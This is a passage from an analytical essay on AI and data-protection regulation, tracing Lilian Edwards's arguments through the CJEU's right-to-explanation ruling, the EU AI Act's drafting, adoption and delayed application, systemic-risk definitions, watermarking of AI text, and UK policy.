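The second case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The judges used Recital 71 to interpret the article and reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people cannot contest a decision they do not understand.

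The Court also said that an explanation must describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex formula is not enough, nor is a detailed account of every step. Designers of expert systems had learned decades earlier that a bare trace of a program's logic means little to its users. For credit profiling, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is Edwards and Veale's sensitivity-based explanation, and the invented applicant's "£5,000 more income, or 10 more months" would be a good example.

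A company that claims a trade secret must now show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Austria's rule generally excluding access to trade secrets was therefore unlawful. The 2017 doubts about recitals and timing have been resolved, and the doubt about secrecy is much smaller. But the Court ruled on decisions under Article 22 and did not endorse Edwards and Veale's view that Article 15 also covers partly automated decisions.

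CK's experience still supports the argument about the transparency fallacy. The Austrian regulator took her side, and in October 2019 a court confirmed that the company had broken the law. The company gave her no further information, yet the city authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that the company had done enough. The information she had described her credit as very good, although the profile used against her had rated her a bad risk. More than five years after she won, the Court of Justice sent the case back for the court in Vienna to apply its answer.

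Edwards's 2025 complaint about weak enforcement fits these facts, although she was thinking mainly of the Irish regulator. In CK's case, the regulator acted but enforcement failed later.

### New legislation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer uses the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, if that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 omits the word "solely", so it can cover decisions by a human who relies on a machine's advice. Edwards and Veale had identified the exclusion of such decisions as the largest gap in Article 22. Individuals still have to know about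 the new right and use it, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

The UK has diverged from the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR and allows most significant decisions to be fully automated, but sets tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as data about health or race. Organisations must give people information about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so token human review no longer exempts it from the rules. The new safeguards do not mention explanation, and EU rulings made after 2020 do not bind British courts.

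The European Commission proposed its own change to Article 22 in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. National governments then discussed a new draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. This draft appears to drop the changes to Article 22, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The European Parliament must also agree to any amendment, so the draft did not settle the matter. If Article 22 stays unchanged, the Court's reading of it as a ban that applies even when nobody complains will still stand.

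## The EU AI Act, from the 2021 draft to 2026

The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI, including some police use of live facial recognition in public places. It allowed a longer list of high-risk uses, in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, only if the provider first certified that the system met set requirements. A few other uses, such as chatbots, needed little more than a label, and the draft imposed no duties on the rest. The Commission took the certification method from EU product safety law, under which a toy manufacturer checks a toy against safety requirements before selling it.

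Edwards spent part of 2021–22 on secondment to the Ada Lovelace Institute, where she led work on the future of global AI regulation. *Expert opinion* (Edwards, 2022), her analysis of the draft AI Act, came out on 31 March 2022. She called the draft "an excellent starting point" but found four problems and proposed four solutions. She thought it was already too late for major structural changes to the draft in Brussels, so she was also writing for countries that might copy the EU.

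### A system that passes through many hands

In 2022, Edwards argued that an AI system is often not much like a product, although the 2011 principles had declared that robots are products. A dishwasher's manufacturer knows best how to make it safe, and the machine changes little once installed. An AI system may learn from new data, run inside a larger platform or serve purposes its developer never considered. The same facial recognition system could admit people to a prison or track shoppers for advertising, so nobody can assess its risk without knowing how it will be used.

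The 2021 draft put most duties on the provider. The deployer, which the draft confusingly called the "user", had a small role unless it made a "substantial modification" to the system. Yet some requirements, such as human oversight, work only if the deployer carries them out.

In an example Edwards gave, an academic researcher puts a new method for training models online for free, and a start-up uses it in a free machine-learning service. A cloud company builds the start-up's trained model into software it sells, and a government department buys the software to deliver a public service. The training and testing data come from suppliers around the world.

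If the department uses the software to decide who gets housing benefit, the system becomes high-risk only at this last step, because decisions about public benefits were on the high-risk list. The researcher published a general method and may have no contract with anyone. The start-up and the cloud company can each say they never intended a high-risk use. The department did intend one, but it may have no access to the model or the training data, no engineers who could alter the software and no right to alter it under the licence. If the system wrongly rejects disabled applicants more often than others, the department is the closest to the harm but the least able to find its cause.

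National governments dealt with half of this in their draft of November 2021. It required anyone who put general-purpose AI to a high-risk use to certify it, but not the company that supplied the AI. Edwards objected that this excused Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which control the models and data and can afford to test them.

Her first solution was to make provider and deployer jointly responsible, with duties that depend on who can change the system at each stage. EU courts had begun to divide responsibility for personal data in a similar way. A deployer that used a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose would also get access to training or testing data. Joint responsibility is a good principle but hard to turn into a rule, as Edwards acknowledged. A supplier with thousands of customers cannot study what each one does.

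### The people affected

The 2021 draft gave no rights to a person refused housing benefit by an authority using an AI system. They had no say when the provider certified the system or when industry-dominated bodies wrote the technical standards, and the draft gave them no way to complain afterwards. Edwards thought this was indefensible in a law meant to protect fundamental rights. Under the GDPR, complaints from individuals and activists had been as important to enforcement as the regulators.

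In line with her 2017 warning about relying on individuals, Edwards wanted an institution to do most of the work of pursuing complaints. An EU AI ombudsman would collect complaints from different countries, look for patterns and send grouped "super-complaints" to a regulator or court for priority treatment. It would also help civil society groups bring cases on behalf of many people. Like her privacy tax of 2004, the ombudsman would spare victims from suing one by one. Edwards also suggested a standing panel of citizens to comment on systems before their release, and more money for civil society groups to take part in setting standards.

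### Lists without criteria

The draft listed banned and high-risk uses without saying what they had in common. National governments then added insurance and "digital critical infrastructure" with little explanation, but left out emotion recognition, which many people consider unscientific. Edwards called such lists political compromises. Without a stated test, courts can hardly review the lists, and it is difficult to argue that a new use belongs on them.

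The 2021 draft contained criteria for adding uses to the high-risk list later. Edwards wanted to adapt these into a test for every system from the start, and ideally to have a third party certify the result.

The Commission argued that fixed lists give certainty, because a provider only has to check whether its system is on the list and does not have to judge how dangerous its own product is. Edwards accepted that providers might game a test they applied to themselves, so she wanted outside audits, though these would add cost and delay. A fixed list has a real advantage for small companies, which can check it in an afternoon, but it does not cover dangerous uses that nobody thought of in 2021 until somebody amends it.

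### Assessing the effects on rights

The draft mentioned risks to fundamental rights 80 times but did not require a general assessment of them. High-risk systems had to meet the draft's requirements, but providers could usually certify their own compliance. Only three of the relevant articles mentioned fundamental rights. Search engines, content moderation and most targeted advertising fell outside those requirements. Edwards called this a step backwards from the GDPR, which she said already required an impact assessment for every machine-learning system that processes personal data. This overstated the duty, which covers only high-risk processing, as she recognised elsewhere in the opinion.

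Her fourth solution was for providers and deployers to assess a system's effects on groups and society as well as on individuals. They would consult the people affected, consider whether anyone needed the system, and publish the results. Accredited third parties would check the assessment before release, unless regular audits afterwards could be as effective.

The main objection, which Edwards raised herself, was that assessing every AI system in advance would be expensive, especially for deployers, and that outside certification would cost even more. She joked that the proposal seemed to need its own impact assessment. One way to save money was to narrow the Act, which covered not only machine learning but also traditional rule-based software of the kind she had worked on in the 1980s.

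EDRi and Access Now, another digital rights group, argued that limiting the Act to machine learning could badly damage the protection of rights. Edwards cited a supporting example, SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud that caused a scandal without using advanced machine learning. But Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius had warned that an Act with a wide scope could stop EU countries from making their own rules for the AI it covers, even where it imposes almost no duties. EDRi and Access Now had the stronger argument about high-risk uses, because being refused a benefit is no less harmful when the program is crude. For low-risk software, the objection about national rules is more serious.

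Edwards recommended impact assessments "with some hesitancy" and said they could never be a "silver bullet". Nobody had defined them well, and a single set of aims might not suit everything the Act called AI. They give regulators and the public material for asking questions, but they do not hold anyone to account by themselves. They achieve little if regulators are weak, and she expected the Act's regulators to be weaker than those who enforce the GDPR.

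### The Act as adopted

The EU adopted the Act in 2024, with these results for her proposals.

| Edwards, 2022 | The Act, 2024 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and deployer share responsibility | Article 25: whoever turns a system to a high-risk use becomes its provider, and the original provider must usually help | Responsibility moves to the new provider |
| Providers and deployers assess effects on rights and society | Article 27: public bodies, private firms providing public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must assess effects on rights | No such duty for providers or most private deployers, and no outside audit |
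| A right to complain, and an EU ombudsman | Article 85: anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach | No ombudsman |
| Reviewable criteria for high risk | Article 6: lists remain, but a listed use can escape if it poses no significant risk, for example because the task is narrow and procedural | The provider judges this itself |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose AI | Articles 51–56: providers must document their models, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce it | Duties attach to the model and not to each use |

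Edwards was one of many people asking for changes like these, so their resemblance to her proposals is not evidence that she caused them. She and others also suggested replacing "user" with "deployer", which the EU did.

Article 6 of the final Act lets providers judge whether their own systems are exempt from the high-risk list. This is odd because the Commission had defended lists as a way to spare providers that judgment. Providers who use the exemption must document their reasons and register the system, and they cannot use it for a system that profiles people.

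Article 25 now gives a clearer answer to Edwards's example. Under the official text as amended in July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*), the government department becomes the provider if it repurposes general software for a high-risk use. If the cloud company had sold the software for deciding benefits, the company would be the provider. When the department is the provider, the cloud company must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the department access for testing. The start-up must agree in writing what information and help it will provide. The researcher is exempt from that duty if the method is available under an open-source licence.

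This is a large improvement on the draft, but Article 25 does not expressly give the department the training data. The cloud company can also avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying, perhaps in one sentence of a contract, that nobody may change its software into a high-risk system. The exception is arguably fair, since a company that has honestly ruled out a use should not have to support it, and the department can look for another supplier. But Edwards had described a market in which a few very large companies supply most general-purpose AI, so the department may not find a supplier willing to help.

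### What applies in December 2026

The EU has postponed most of the rules that matter to that department. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, became law in July 2026. It delayed the requirements for high-risk AI because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates below draw on the regulation, the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which was updated in October 2026, and the list of bans in the European Commission's *AI Act*.

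| Date of application | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including complaints and labelling; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI output by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
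| 2 December 2027 | Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products |

Articles 6, 25 and 27 are in the postponed part. People can already complain under Article 85, but for now mainly about breaches of the bans and the labelling rules.

The delay may not be the last. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. There is also an exemption for older systems, which still counts units, as the EU would for dishwashers. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, provided the design does not change significantly.

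Critics of regulation are unhappy too. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and only gave the EU more time.

### Systemic risk

The Act's chapter on general-purpose AI was not in the 2021 draft. Its heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", a term from financial regulation for the danger that a whole system will break down. In 2008, for example, losses spread from one financial institution to another. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, a paper for a June 2026 conference, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that the Act defines the term too narrowly.

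They propose four criteria: the scale and scope of the damage, whether there is collective harm beyond the sum of individual harms, whether the harm may be irreversible, and whether it can spread through complex connections in ways that are hard to predict. Such harm can come from one model that hundreds of services depend on, or from several models that fail together because they learned from similar data. It can also arise when a company builds a model into a large platform, or when an institution relies on a model, as with predictive policing. Their example for platforms is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent.

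The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to an AI model's "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale to the products built on the model. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

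The main problem with the definition is the word "specific". Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 gave false information 40% of the time and the more advanced GPT-4 29%. Because the newer model made fewer errors, it is hard to call false information a risk specific to advanced models, even if more people use the newer model and believe it. A model can also lose its systemic-risk status when a better one appears, even though it is as dangerous as before. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a looser reading of the definition, but conclude that the Act's computing threshold and the official guidelines support a stricter one.

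They also object to the reference to the market, since false information can damage democratic debate without any obvious economic effect. They prefer the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess an open-ended list of harms, including discrimination, whether or not their technology is advanced. Edwards had criticised the AI Act in 2022 for relying on lists, but new technology is less likely to make the Digital Services Act's list out of date because it covers kinds of harm rather than particular uses, as the AI Act's does.

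The official code of practice of July 2025 puts most emphasis on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It lists discrimination only among the wider risks for providers to consider.

Hacker and colleagues want legislators to remove both the link to the most advanced models and the market requirement from the definition of systemic risk. They say legislators could still limit the heaviest duties to certain models, for instance by computing power or company size, but should present this as a practical choice rather than part of the definition. They also want companies that combine AI with a large platform to assess the two together.

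The argument about definitions is convincing, but the proposed replacement is very broad. Hacker and colleagues tried their criteria on large-scale discrimination, false information and environmental damage, and all three qualified. They excluded isolated errors but gave no threshold for when errors become systemic, so a regulator would have to choose one. Sexual deepfakes support their claim that ordinary image models can do widespread harm. But the EU can deal with such harm in other ways, since the ninth ban applies to any system, however advanced.

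### Labelling AI text

Article 50 of the Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. The AI company Anthropic announced that it would comply by watermarking text from its Claude models. A language model often chooses at random between words that work equally well, and the watermark adds a pattern to these choices that a detector can find. Some users objected that the watermark would make their own writing look machine-made when they had only used Claude to help.

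Edwards defended Anthropic in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026), a post for CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. Anthropic had said openly that a mark shows only that Claude may have processed the text. Article 50 allows a mark but does not require one where AI only helps with standard editing. Text is also harder to mark than images, because copying it into another document loses the information stored in the original file.

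She was more doubtful about the duty itself. She expects ordinary people to accept automatic labels, unscrupulous people to evade them, and others to remove them or switch to a service without them. A developer had already released a tool that he said could remove Claude's watermark. If she is right, the labels will mostly appear on content from people who did not intend to deceive anyone.

### The UK

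The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Edwards told Solicitors Journal in October 2025 that this had frustrated her when the EU finalised its law. British companies mostly deploy AI that others have developed, and those that sell it in Europe must follow the EU's rules anyway, so she saw little to gain from the UK taking a different approach. She also rejected the idea that regulation stifles innovation. She argued that nobody would buy cars that regularly burst into flames, and said a senior Google lawyer had once told her that the company mainly wanted European rules to be the same everywhere.

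By the time of the interview she was less sure about alignment. The "Brussels effect", through which EU rules become a model for the rest of the world, had worked for the GDPR. She now saw a "Mar-a-Lago effect", with Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among those pushing back against European regulation. Britain might benefit from having stayed out and could present itself as a friendlier home for American platforms, though she said this might be luck rather than strategy.

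The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, it found that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm, which is very close to what Edwards had proposed for the EU.

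If Edwards is right that Britain mostly deploys AI, British organisations usually end up with the liability. That is a reason for the UK to legislate even if staying outside the EU's rules attracts some American companies. But copying Article 25 would not be enough, because a developer could still avoid helping a deployer by ruling out high-risk uses in advance.
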